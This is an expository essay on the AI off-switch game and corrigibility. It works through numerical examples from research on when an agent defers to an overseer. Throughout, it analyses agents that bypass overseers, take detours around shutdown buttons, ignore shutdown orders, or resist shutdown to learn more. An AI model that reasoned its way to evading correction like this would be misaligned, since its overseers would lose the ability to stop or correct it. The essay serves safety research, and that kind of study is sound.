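Suppose the food is spoiled with probability 0.6, which makes sending the pallets to landfill worth 10, and the overseer has a buyer for it with probability 0.4, which makes sending them there worth −10.

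- Act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6
- Switch off: 0

So Δ, the expected harm that the overseer prevents, is 4. An agent that was 99% sure the food was spoiled would get 9.8 by acting and 9.9 by waiting. It would still wait, but Δ would be only 0.1.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this reasoning exactly analogous to a theorem about the value of information. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets out the version that I. J. Good proved in 1967. Somebody has to pick one option f from a set, and can either pick now or first observe a signal o. The value of any one option now is the average of its values after each signal. After each signal the best option is worth at least as much as that one, so

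Σₒ p(o) · max_f E[f | o] ≥ max_f E[f]

In the game, the overseer's signal is either a press or a permission, and the agent's options are to do the action or stay off. A rational overseer's choice reveals whether U is positive or negative, which is all the agent needs to know about U to choose well.

### An overseer who makes mistakes

Now let the overseer make the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is worth

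0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

Acting is still worth 2, so the agent waits only if e is below 0.4. If it is 90% sure that the food is spoiled, acting is worth 8 and waiting is worth 9 − 10e, so the threshold falls to 0.1.

In general, if the action is worth v with probability p and −v otherwise, waiting is worth v(p − e), acting v(2p − 1), and switching off 0. Therefore

Δ = v · (min{p, 1 − p} − e)

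The agent's best guess about the action is wrong with probability min{p, 1 − p}. So when the stakes are equal, the agent defers if and only if the overseer is less likely to be wrong than the agent is. It is indifferent when both are equally likely to be wrong.

An agent that is certain of U expects never to be wrong, so waiting is optimal for it only if the overseer is fully rational (Corollary 1). Its incentive to wait, Δ, is −U(1 − π(U)) for a good action and U · π(U) for a bad one (the paper swaps the two cases by mistake). Both are negative if she has any chance of making a mistake. Even with a perfect overseer, Δ is only 0, so the agent again has no reason to care about the switch.

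Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think an agent should always defer. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and a toddler would be unlikely to understand any problem with the driving.

The calculation extends to any belief about U and any pattern of mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* shows that the agent's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the probability that the overseer chooses correctly in each case. Let G be the probability that the action is good times its average benefit, and L the probability that it is bad times its average harm. If she stops good actions with probability e₊ and lets bad ones through with probability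 e₋, then

value of waiting = G(1 − e₊) − L · e₋

(The last term in the printed theorem has 1 − e₋, but the proof gives the correct term.) Acting is worth G − L, so the agent prefers acting to waiting when G · e₊ > L · (1 − e₋), that is, when the benefit the overseer would block exceeds the harm she would prevent.

The two kinds of mistake can affect the agent's decision to defer very differently. For the agent that is 90% sure about the pallets, G is 9, L is 1, and acting is worth 8. Suppose one overseer allows every good action and misses 30% of the bad ones. Waiting for her is worth 9 − 0.3 = 8.7, so the agent waits. Another overseer catches every bad action but also stops 30% of the good ones. Waiting for her is worth only 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, so the agent bypasses her. A confident agent will therefore defer to a lax overseer and bypass a strict one, which is roughly the opposite of what a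 safety team would want.

The threshold also depends on the stakes. If wrongly dumping the food loses 50 instead of 10, L rises to 5 and acting is worth 4. With a single error rate e, waiting is worth 9 − 14e, and the threshold rises from 0.1 to 5/14, or about 0.36. In general, this threshold is the smaller of G and L divided by their sum. An agent that recognises how much damage it could do therefore has more reason to ask.

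Standard game theory assumes rational players, so the paper treats a mistaken overseer as a rational player who has, with some probability, the opposite utility function. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, call this counterintuitive, since people who make mistakes aren't trying to make themselves worse off. The objection matters little when there are only two options, because the only possible mistake is to pick the worse one. It would matter with three options, where a mistaken overseer might pick the second best.

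### Normal beliefs

People tend to make more mistakes when less is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with a "noisily rational" overseer, who allows an action worth U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

If β is close to 0 she is almost always right, and if it is very large she might as well toss a coin. They also assume that the agent's belief about U follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². Theorem 2 then gives

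Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

C is the event that the overseer corrects the agent, by pressing the off switch when μ is positive or allowing the action when μ is negative. The slope π′(U) measures her responsiveness, meaning how much her chance of allowing the action rises when the action gets slightly better.

The proof uses an identity for normal distributions: E[U · π(U)] = μ · E[π(U)] + σ² · E[π′(U)]. If μ is positive, the best alternative to waiting is acting, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves σ² · E[π′(U)] − μ · (1 − E[π(U)]), where 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability that the overseer presses the off switch. If μ is negative, the best alternative is switching off, which is worth 0, and the same formula follows.

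The term |μ| · P(C) is the loss that corrections would cause if they came at random, as in the lightning case. The other term is what the agent gains because they don't come at random. It is the product of the agent's uncertainty and the overseer's average responsiveness, so it is zero if either is zero. If the overseer is on average *more* likely to press when the action is better, this term is negative and waiting is never optimal. For a noisily rational overseer, average responsiveness is E[π(1 − π)]/β. It is low when β is large, and also when she is very predictable, because the agent learns little from a press by someone who nearly always presses.

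Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found the exact boundary for this case. Waiting is optimal if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

For σ = 1 and β = 1, the limit is 0.5. An agent with μ = 0.48 therefore waits, but its incentive, by Theorem 2, is only about 0.200 − 0.193 = 0.007. If the overseer were less reliable, with β = 2, the limit would be 0.25 and the same agent would act without asking. As β approaches 0, the limit grows without bound, which agrees with Theorem 1.

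### What doubt costs the designers

More uncertainty gives an agent a stronger incentive to wait, so a designer could strengthen that incentive by making the agent less sure than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a designer who programs an agent for customers she hasn't met. The agent gets a noisy reading of each customer's preferences, and the designer can make it treat the reading as noisier than it is. In their model, the agent produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Uncertainty beyond that point keeps raising Δ but lowers the value, because an agent that can't tell good actions from bad ones can't pick a good one to propose. The value falls faster when the agent has more actions to choose from.

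The pallet example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose the evidence justifies 90% confidence that the food is spoiled, and the overseer errs 20% of the time. Acting is then worth 8 and waiting 7. If the designers make the agent only 60% sure, it calculates 2 for acting and 4 for waiting, so it waits. The overseer then gets 7 on average when she could have had 8. If the designers accept this loss because they don't trust the 90%, the agent shouldn't be 90% sure to begin with.

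### Learning from the overseer's choices

In the original game, the agent already has its belief when play begins. Benavoli and colleagues add the step in which it forms that belief. Their version is a signalling game, in which a player with private information sends a message and another player acts on it. The message is a set of comparisons. In their example, the overseer wants to make a good risotto and tells the agent that she prefers 6.5 units of butter to 3.5, 7 to 5, and so on. The agent uses these comparisons to work out a probability distribution over her possible utility functions. It then compares a new recipe with her best existing one, and can use the new recipe, ask her, or do nothing.

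Their overseer is boundedly rational. Random noise affects each of her comparisons, so she is unreliable about similar recipes and reliable about very different ones. The results match those of the original game:

| | Agent certain of her utility | Agent uncertain of her utility |
|---|---|---|
| Rational overseer | Asking is as good as the best alternative | Asking is always optimal |
| Overseer who makes errors | Asking is never optimal | Asking is optimal if the uncertainty is large enough compared with the errors |

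Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deferring to a fallible overseer, but not sufficient. If asking carries a penalty, an agent that is certain never asks even a rational overseer, because it expects to gain nothing from the answer. An uncertain agent asks a rational overseer only when the answer is worth more than the penalty. The agent that was 99% sure about the pallets wouldn't ask if the penalty were more than 0.1. Benavoli and colleagues advise an overseer who values her off switch not to penalise the agent for consulting her.

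An agent can be certain of a wrong estimate. Benavoli and colleagues point out that their results depend only on whether the agent works with a single estimate of the overseer's utility or with a distribution. They ran 1,000 simulations, each with a random utility function and 30 noisy comparisons, which they gave to four versions of the agent. One version kept only the most probable utility function, as an ordinary neural network would, and it never asked the overseer, which the theorem guarantees. The other three kept distributions calculated with different degrees of accuracy, yet made similar decisions. An agent may therefore need only a rough estimate of its own uncertainty.

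Sometimes the overseer can't rank two options. They may be too close for her to tell apart, or each may be better in a different respect she cares about, such as taste or health. The agent can then rule out an option only if another is better by every relevant standard. The results in the table carry over with little change, except that the agent sometimes has no best option.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) that forcing the overseer to choose between options she can't compare weakens the agent's reason to defer. She may choose one option today and the other tomorrow, and the agent can't distinguish this from error. Developers who train language models on human preferences commonly force such choices by showing people two answers and asking which is better. If the argument is right,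 developers should let people reply that they can't say.

### Two agents and one overseer

Two agents may stop deferring when they act together, even if each would defer alone. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a firm with two advertising campaigns. A separate agent runs each campaign, and one marketing manager can stop either. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them, and the total value is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other −0.48, with σ = 1 and β = 1.

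If the second agent is switched off, the first gets 0.49 by waiting and 0.48 by acting, so it waits. But if the second agent launches its campaign without asking, the first expects −0.10 from launching too and −0.18 from waiting. Waiting would let the manager run the other campaign alone, which the first agent thinks is the worst outcome. The second agent reasons the same way, and both bypass the manager in the only equilibrium where neither randomises.

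When the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, agents that defer individually also defer as a group. A small departure from additivity can change that. Suppose an agent expects 0.4 from its action, below the 0.5 limit for deferring, and doing both actions adds a bonus of 0.15. If the other agent acts, the first expects to add 0.55 and stops deferring.

### Hearing the overseer and obeying her

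Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model has an important limitation in making the overseer the agent's *only* source of information about U. An agent with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself. Suppose the agent starts out 60% sure that dumping the pallets is right, and the overseer is wrong about them 10% of the time. With only that to go on, the agent defers to her. Now suppose it can also run a test that is wrong 5% of the time. If the test favours dumping them, the agent becomes about 97% sure. It is then less likely to be wrong than she is, so it bypasses her.

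Thorstad counts the off-switch game among the formal results used to argue that shutdown need not be so difficult. Neth finds the game less reassuring, and some of his objections concern Good's theorem. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. It also assumes that learning is free and changes nothing else, although asking the overseer might change what the overseer wants.

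Neth doubts that real agents will meet these conditions. Designers might prefer an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, as many people do, and such an agent sometimes refuses free information because it might mislead. Updating by the rules of probability is also computationally intractable in general, and an advanced agent would probably realise that its own updating might go wrong. However small the chance of such an error, there is some situation in which the agent would maximise expected utility by turning information down, though this doesn't show how often such situations would arise.

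How much these doubts matter depends on who carries out the overseer's decision. If pressing the switch shuts the agent down automatically, the agent doesn't have to update. With a rational overseer, it gets max{U, 0} by waiting, which is at least as good as acting immediately or switching itself off, whatever the value of U. Giving extra weight to bad outcomes is therefore no reason to refuse to wait. Neth's doubts about updating apply to the version of the game in which the agent hears the overseer's answer and then decides what to do.

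His other objection applies even to an agent that meets all of Good's conditions. The overseer's signal may be wrong. A noisy channel might turn a yes into a no, or she might be lying, deceiving herself, or answering strategically. In Neth's example an assistant called Rob could book an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice, and thinks that the booking is worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. So it is good with probability 0.9 and worth 45 on average when good, and it is worth −5 on average when bad. Booking at once is worth 40. If Alice's signal is wrong with probability e, asking is worth

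0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 + 0.1 × e × (−5) = 40.5 − 41e

Rob therefore books without asking once e exceeds about 1.2%. For a more confident assistant, the threshold would be lower still.

At an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40. Listening to Alice and then deciding freely is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. Good's theorem guarantees that an agent won't lose by listening, but deferring also means giving up the option of ignoring the answer. The payoffs of the game show how much this matters. Waiting and acting lead to different results only if the overseer presses, so the advantage of waiting over acting is

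−P(press) · E[U | press]

The agent in the off-switch game gains by leaving its switch alone only if learning of a press would lead it to expect harm from its action. It therefore leaves the switch alone only when a press would persuade it to stop anyway. If the overseer wants to stop the agent because its judgement has gone wrong, a press might not persuade it, in which case it will already have bypassed her.

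A referee of Neth's paper replied that an agent *shouldn't* always defer if signals can mislead, as the example of the toddler in the car also shows. Neth agrees that not deferring can be rational. He thinks it looks acceptable from outside when the agent's prior, its initial belief about what people want, is sensible, but can look very bad when the prior is strange. He imagines a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. An agent that thought people were likely enough to hate this would ask first, because a large possible harm raises the threshold for acting without asking, but an agent that was confident they wouldn't mind would go ahead.

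Designers could try to prevent this by making the agent ignore the possibility of misleading signals. Neth points out that such an agent would be bad at any task that requires understanding people, and giving it a false model of its overseer can cause other failures of deference. The game was appealing because an uncertain agent would defer while it learned, so designers wouldn't have to write down the right utility function. But when signals are fallible, whether the agent defers depends on its prior over utility functions, and Neth expects the right prior to be as hard to specify as the right utility function.

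## When the agent's model of the overseer is wrong

Neth's worry about strange priors applies to every agent that defers because of what it believes. The off-switch theorems rank options using the agent's own probabilities, and they hold even if those probabilities are inaccurate.

Suppose the warehouse agent plans to send another batch of pallets to landfill, which is worth 10 if the food is spoiled and −10 if it isn't. The true chance of spoilage is 0.3, and the agent initially believes this. It then finds two earlier approvals of the plan in its records. It treats each as an independent judgement by someone who is wrong 5% of the time, so each multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19. The odds go from 3:7 to about 155:1, and the agent is now 99% sure the food is spoiled. In fact, both approvals came from a night clerk who approves everything. The overseer on duty tonight really is wrong 5%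 of the time, and the agent knows that.

| Agent's move | Value by its own estimate | True average value |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 9.8 | −4 |
| Wait | 9.4 | 2.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

So the agent acts without asking, and the overseer ends up 6.5 worse off on average than if the agent had waited. The agent's arithmetic is correct. It would also have bypassed an overseer who was wrong only 2% of the time, because it expected its own error rate to be 1%.

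The agent can also be wrong about the overseer. Suppose it is correctly 90% sure about the pallets but thinks she errs 15% of the time, when she really errs 5% of the time. It values waiting at 7.5 and acting at 8, so it acts, even though waiting is really worth 8.5.

### Learning from orders

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a class of two-player games in which an agent and an overseer share a payoff that only the overseer knows. The agent tries to maximise this payoff, and has to learn what it is by observing and interacting with her.

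*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a version with many separate rounds. In each round the overseer orders an action and the agent decides whether to carry it out. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as speed and cost, and only the overseer knows the weights. She is again noisily rational. One agent follows every order. Another estimates the weights from all her orders so far and takes the action that is best by that estimate.

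If the second agent's model is right and it acts on the average of its updated beliefs, it never does worse on average than the obedient one in any round (Theorem 1). It can always follow the order, so it disobeys only when it expects to gain. The best agent obeys every order if and only if the overseer is perfectly rational (Theorem 3), so requiring blind obedience to any other overseer loses some value.

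Milli and colleagues measure obedience as the probability that the agent follows an order. As the agent's estimate approaches the true weights, obedience approaches the probability that the overseer ordered the best action (Theorem 2). If she orders the best action 80% of the time, the agent ends up following 80% of her orders. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, obedience fell as the agent learned. Less rational overseers slowed the learning because their orders were weaker evidence, but they increased the agent's eventual advantage over plain obedience.

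All of this assumes that the agent's list of features is complete. Suppose a forklift can take a slow, a medium or a fast route, with speeds of −1, 0 and 1. The overseer orders the medium route because it is the only one that avoids the people working on the floor. If the agent's model contains only speed, no weight on speed makes the medium route strictly best, because a positive weight favours the fast route and a negative weight favours the slow one. An agent that has learned from earlier orders that the overseer likes speed will treat this order as a mistake and take the fast route. If the model also had a feature for avoiding people, the agent could make sense of the order and learn from it.

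Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. An agent that was missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. An agent with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than it would have been with the true model, but still eventually reached the full advantage. They therefore recommend giving the agent a model with too many features rather than too few.

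How the agent estimates the weights also matters. A maximum-likelihood agent has no prior and picks the weights that make the overseer's orders most probable. If the cap on the size of the weights is high enough, it follows her first order whenever some set of weights would make that order best. An agent with a prior may refuse even then. A wrong belief about how noisy her choices are also doesn't affect the maximum-likelihood agent's actions. The probability it assigns to her orders depends only on the ratio of the weights to the noise, so a wrong noise level rescales all the weights and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged (Theorem 5). The agent that would be optimal under a correct model uses a prior, which doesn't rescale with the weights, so the same mistake can change its actions.

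Milli and colleagues used the first-order result to design a test for missing features in the agent's model. The agent obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks whether each order, taken alone, could make sense under its model. If too many could not, the model is probably missing features, and the agent goes on obeying indefinitely. This agent did better than the plain maximum-likelihood agent when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

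*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error that this check doesn't catch. The overseer repeatedly orders the better of two actions, but a programming mistake makes the agent treat the two as one action, which it always carries out as the worse one. It predicts every order correctly during the trial period, so it passes the check and then does the worse action forever. If the better action was shutting down, the agent now ignores every shutdown order while its records show complete agreement with the overseer. A longer list of features wouldn't help, because the mistake is in how the agent represents its own actions.

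### A sign error and a shutdown button

Carey's main examples modify the games of Milli and colleagues so that the agent may have the wrong reward function. The agent chooses between a safe plan worth 1 to the overseer and a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the overseer knows which. The risky plan is therefore worth either 2 or −50 to her. The agent has this formula with probability 0.9 and a version with a sign error, 2 + 52θ, with probability 0.1. Under the second formula, the risky plan is worth 2 or 54. The agent does not know that its formula might be wrong, and it assumes that the overseer gives the best order at least 99% of the time and otherwise picks one at random.

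For each game, Carey asks whether the overseer has any policy that gives her a positive expected payoff. Without a shutdown button, she has no such policy. The faulty agent prefers the risky plan whatever θ is, so her orders can't change its choice. In the 5% of cases where the agent is faulty and θ is 1, she loses 50, which lowers her average by 2.5. Even if she got the maximum of 2 in every other case, her average would be 1.9 − 2.5 = −0.6.

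We can now let the overseer order a shutdown, worth 0, after the agent has started the risky plan but before any harm is done. This doesn't help if the agent treats the order as evidence. Shutting down is worse than continuing for both values of θ under the faulty formula, so the agent has no hypothesis under which the overseer would sensibly give the order, and it can only conclude that the order is one of her rare random choices.

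Carey then makes shutdown automatic, so that the agent stops whenever the overseer orders it to. This works because she can order the safe plan and then order a shutdown if the agent starts on the risky one. She gets 1 from a sound agent and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

The trouble returns when the agent can reach the risky plan by a path that avoids the point where she can stop it. A faulty agent takes that path because she might order a shutdown by accident, and the detour costs nothing. Carey tries two ways of removing this motive by changing the agent's reward for shutting down. Carey's 2018 version of *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* gives the rewards explicitly:

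| Version of the game | What goes wrong | Requirement that fails | Overseer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown order is only evidence | Faulty agent ignores it | Shut down when told | Negative |
| Shutdown is automatic | Nothing | None | 0.9 available |
| Automatic, with a free detour | Faulty agent takes the detour | Don't prevent a press; keep successors stoppable | Negative |
| Detour, and 100 for shutting down | Sound and faulty agents both shut themselves down | Don't press your own button | 0 |
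| Detour costs 0.01, and shutdown pays what continuing would | Nothing | None | 0.9 available |
| Detour gains 0.01, and shutdown pays what continuing would | Faulty agent takes the detour | Don't prevent a press; keep successors stoppable | Negative |

The reward of 100 fails because the designers can't give it only to faulty agents. If they knew which agents were faulty, they would fix them.

The last two rows use a simple form of utility indifference. Once the agent reaches the point where the overseer can stop it, it values shutting down and carrying on equally. But it chooses whether to go there beforehand, so a gain or loss of 0.01 from the detour determines its choice. Carey thinks a small gain is as realistic as a small loss, since the agent might find another use for the button's parts. He also interprets the detour as the agent removing the part of itself that can shut down, so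 he counts it as violating the requirement to keep successors stoppable. The more careful formula of Soares and colleagues wouldn't prevent the detour either, because it has the agent rank its first actions by their value if nobody presses the button.

One could instead adjust the rewards continually so that the agent is exactly indifferent, but then its choice is often undefined. If it breaks ties by deferring to the overseer, it defers wherever its actions can affect the chance of shutdown, and there is little point in giving it any autonomy. Carey leaves this problem unsolved.

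The negative payoffs depend on the numbers he chose. If the sign error had a probability of 1% instead of 10%, it would lower her average by only 0.25, and even without a button she could average about 1.2 by giving honest orders. But the faulty agent, which the button is meant for, would behave as before.

The theorem that an inferring agent never does worse than an obedient one assumes that the agent's updated beliefs are correct, but here they never approach the truth. Carey calls the theorems about deference "no substitute for a working shutdown button." He argues that for them to apply in practice, the agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Designers would have to use approximations, which would also have to be free of bugs.

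Any shutdown button depends on some part of the system working, and Carey wants that part to be small. He asks for a simple module, ideally one that programmers can verify, that monitors for shutdown commands and overrides everything else. The agent should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it, even when its rewards, its prior or its list of actions are wrong. Automatic shutdown in his games already provides the override, but none of his patches reliably removes the agent's incentive to get around it. He thinks a design that meets all these conditions is feasible within the CIRL framework, but he doesn't give one. Carey and Everitt's later definitions are instead based on what the agent does, regardless of what it believes.

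### Fully updated deference

An older objection concerns an agent that has learned all it expects to learn. The objection comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky is its main advocate. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an example about paperclips and staples. CHAI is the research centre founded by Stuart Russell, and "assistance games" is a newer name for CIRL.

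An agent is making blue paperclips when somebody lunges for its off switch. It concludes that people don't want blue paperclips, which leaves two equally likely theories: they want red paperclips, or they want yellow staples. If it picks one, or makes half of each, it expects to achieve half of the possible value. If it lets itself be switched off, people will pursue what they want and achieve some share of the possible value, as the agent measures it. So it accepts shutdown if it expects that share to be above a half. With more theories, the required share is much smaller.

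But the agent can also resist, find out which theory is right and then act on it. If finding out uses up 5% of the value, this option is worth 0.95, and the agent accepts shutdown only if it expects people to achieve more than 0.95 by its standard. Its uncertainty made it defer only while it had no better way to find out which theory was right.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows the same motive in an off-switch game repeated for 100 rounds. The agent has two possible actions, and nobody can force it to shut down. In the first round, it proposes one action and the overseer tells it to shut down. It would comply in a one-round game, but here the other action might be worth something in the remaining 99 rounds, so it does nothing for a round and then proposes that action. Letting the overseer answer "wait" as well as "shut down" removes the motive, because an overseer who chooses "shut down"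 over "wait" is telling the agent that it has nothing else worth proposing.

This repair works only if the agent trusts the overseer's answers. If she wrongly says "shut down" 10% of the time, and the agent knows it, the agent may again do better by staying on. Her mistakes probably become more common as the plans she has to judge get longer. She could judge one small action at a time, but answering would then take up a lot of her time, and an agent whose objective penalizes using her time will sometimes act without asking.

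The post presents the way these agents fail as somewhat reassuring. They tend to pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the overseer has just rejected. Carey's faulty agent carries out exactly that plan and loses her 50. The agents in the post behave differently because they have correct models of the payoff and of the overseer's mistakes. One commenter argues that the post should have treated wrong models as a bigger worry than irrational overseers. An irrational overseer does little harm if the agent knows exactly how she is irrational, and the commenter thinks fully updated deference is a problem because the agent's model of her, or its prior over her values, is wrong.

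On that view, the objection matters little if the agent's hypotheses include the right utility function and its model of people leads it to that function, because it will then resist shutdown only when shutdown would be a mistake. If all its hypotheses are wrong, or it misreads the evidence, it will resist just as firmly, for reasons that look equally good to it. An overseer who sees an agent resisting can't tell whether it has learned the right utility function.

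Those who favour uncertainty reply that designers should keep the prior broad and the model of the overseer rich, so that the agent's hypotheses still include the true one and a press of the off switch can still surprise it. In an exchange with Yudkowsky reported by Astral Codex Ten, Russell describes an agent that starts from a weak prior and converges gradually, and he maintains that it would let itself be switched off. One objection is that designers have only swapped the problem of specifying human values for the problem of specifying how to learn them. Russell answers that this is progress, since someone who can't guess the square root of a trillion-digit number can still write an algorithm that finds it.

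Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning values is probably far simpler than the values themselves, but says that if the rule leads to the wrong values, "its metaness doesn't help at all on corrigibility." With a perfect rule, the agent would do what people want but wouldn't let them shut it down.

The simulations by Milli and colleagues give the reply some support, since extra features made their agent more obedient. But the overseer in those simulations made the kind of random mistakes the agent expected. A broad prior over values doesn't protect an agent that mistakes a clerk's automatic approvals for considered judgements, because the agent will keep learning from those approvals and become more confident.

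A related dispute in 2026 concerns whether advanced agents will treat their goals as settled. *The Veto Variable* calls an agent settled if it sees no corrective value in human intervention, either as evidence about its goal or as a way of catching its own errors. An agent can therefore be certain of its goal without being settled. Suppose an agent knows what it should do but has a 10% chance of a slip that would lower its payoff by 20, and the overseer catches half of these slips. Catching them raises the agent's expected payoff by 1. If she also has a 2% chance of interrupting good work worth 10, the interruptions lower it by 0.2, so the agent gains by keeping her. An agent that has fully updated on human values might still want an overseer if it doubts its own competence.

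Any estimate of how many real systems would be settled in this sense is conjecture. The paper acknowledges that there is dispute about how common settled goals are, and that nobody has tested whether agents also regard their own competence as settled.

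## When the agent knows things the overseer does not

The agents discussed so far usually bypassed their overseer because one side had made a mistake. Private information can lead an agent to do the same even when neither side has. For example, the warehouse agent might read hundreds of temperature sensors that nobody else looks at.

In the Partially Observable Off-Switch Game, Garber and colleagues let the agent and the overseer each see only part of the situation. That is enough to make an agent with the right goal and correct beliefs bypass a perfectly rational overseer.

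### The game and its optimal pairs

The game starts with a random state S, drawn from a distribution that both sides know. The agent and the overseer each receive an observation that depends on S. They then have the same moves as in the original game, and both get the payoff u_a(S) if the action goes ahead and u_o(S) if it doesn't. The overseer's private observation can include her own preferences, so the original game is a special case. Acting with permission gives the same payoff as acting without it, so asking carries no penalty.

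The solution is again the optimal pair of policies. Garber and colleagues prove that neither side needs to randomise. With two possible observations each, the agent therefore has 3² = 9 policies and the overseer has 2² = 4, which makes 36 pairs to compare. Larger games are much harder. Deciding whether any pair reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every large case.

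The main example is about deleting files. The overseer's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has code that works properly on only one version, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Overseer's system | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
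| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the agent always waits. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 to her on average, so she presses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she allows it. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

In the best pair of policies, the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, while the overseer keeps the same policy as before. The payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, which is higher than for any other pair. The agent asks only about modern code because running it on the wrong system crashes the computer, whereas legacy code fails harmlessly.

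Garber and colleagues also identify when full deference is optimal. If the agent's observation adds nothing about the state to what the overseer's observation already reveals, there is an optimal pair in which the agent always waits, and there is one in which it never waits if the overseer's observation adds nothing to the agent's. Both results can hold even when neither side knows the whole state. The original game met the first condition because the agent had no information of its own. In the file example, each side knows something the other doesn't, so neither result applies.

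### Payoff and deference come apart

The warehouse agent can face the same problem. Each night it considers sending a batch of food to landfill. It can see whether the food is spoiled (s = 1) or sound (s = 2). The overseer can't see that, but she knows whether she has a buyer (t = 2) or not (t = 1). All four combinations are equally likely, and keeping the food is worth 0.

| | No buyer (t = 1) | Buyer (t = 2) |
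|---|---|---|
| Spoiled (s = 1) | 5 | 3 |
| Sound (s = 2) | 2 | −9 |

If the agent always waits, she allows the action when she has no buyer, because the action is then worth 3.5 on average, and presses when she has one, because it is then worth −3. Pressing blocks the harmful case, but it also keeps spoiled food on the shelf whenever there is a buyer.

| What the agent does | Combinations in which the food goes to landfill | Expected payoff |
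|---|---|---|
| Always acts | All four | (5 + 3 + 2 − 9)/4 = 0.25 |
| Always waits | The two with no buyer | (5 + 2)/4 = 1.75 |
| Acts if spoiled, waits if sound | All but sound food with a buyer | (5 + 3 + 2)/4 = 2.5 |
| Reports s, then always waits | All but sound food with a buyer | (5 + 3 + 2)/4 = 2.5 |

A payoff of 2.5 is the best possible, because the food goes to landfill in every case where that helps and in no case where it hurts. An agent that cares only about the shared payoff and can't report what it sees must bypass the overseer half the time to reach that payoff. The claim that a well-meaning agent defers therefore holds only if the overseer already knows what the agent knows about the action or the agent can tell her. The agent's deference also can't be inferred from her payoff, since the last two rows have the same payoff but differ completely in deference.

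One could see the bypassing as help. The agent acts alone only when the food is spoiled, and spoiled food should go to landfill whether or not there is a buyer. If the overseer could see the food, she would give the same order. Under a rule that the agent must always wait, she would lose 0.75 a night on average, and she would gain nothing in return if she were certain that the agent meant well.

She can't be certain that the agent means well. Suppose she comes in on a night when she has a buyer and finds the food gone. On her information, landfill was worth −3, and she would have pressed. An agent that wanted an empty warehouse would have done the same thing. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that she has such an agent, which always acts without asking. The well-meaning agent acts without asking on half of all nights, so after one bypass her estimate rises only to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 ×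 0.5), or about 18%. If well-meaning agents always waited, a single bypass would prove that hers was not one of them. Requiring the agent to wait loses her 0.75 a night, but it gives her a rule whose violations she can recognise.

Garber and colleagues argue that an agent that avoids shutdown when this maximises the human's payoff is still a concern, because the payoff function may not capture everything the human cares about. It may only be the function closest to what she appears to pursue, so the best policy under it could be bad for her. Designers then have to trade payoff against deference. A later theorem on ranked objectives, proved in the same setting, ranks deference above payoff.

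Letting the agent report s removes the trade-off only if questions take none of the overseer's time. Always waiting then yields 2.5, the same as acting alone on spoiled food and asking only about sound food. If each question uses 0.1 worth of her time, always waiting yields 2.4 and asking only about sound food yields 2.45, so the agent goes back to bypassing her. Reports also help only if they are true. An agent that wants an empty warehouse could report spoiled food every night, and she would allow it every time, though she would at least have the chance to send somebody to check the food first.

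### More information, less deference

Giving either side more information never lowers the payoff of the best pair. The theorem counts one observation as less informative than another if adding noise to the second can produce the first. The noise on the two sides may depend on a shared random draw, but it must not mix what the two sides see. Suppose an action is worth 2 when two binary digits differ and −1 when they match. If the agent and the overseer each see one digit, the best pair gets 0.75. If the agent sees nothing and the overseer sees only whether the digits differ, the best pair gets 1. Combining the digits this way discards some of the original information but tells the overseer whether the action is worth taking.

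The agent can defer less even though the payoff can't fall. A variant of the file example has three equally likely system versions and two equally likely types of code.

| Overseer's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

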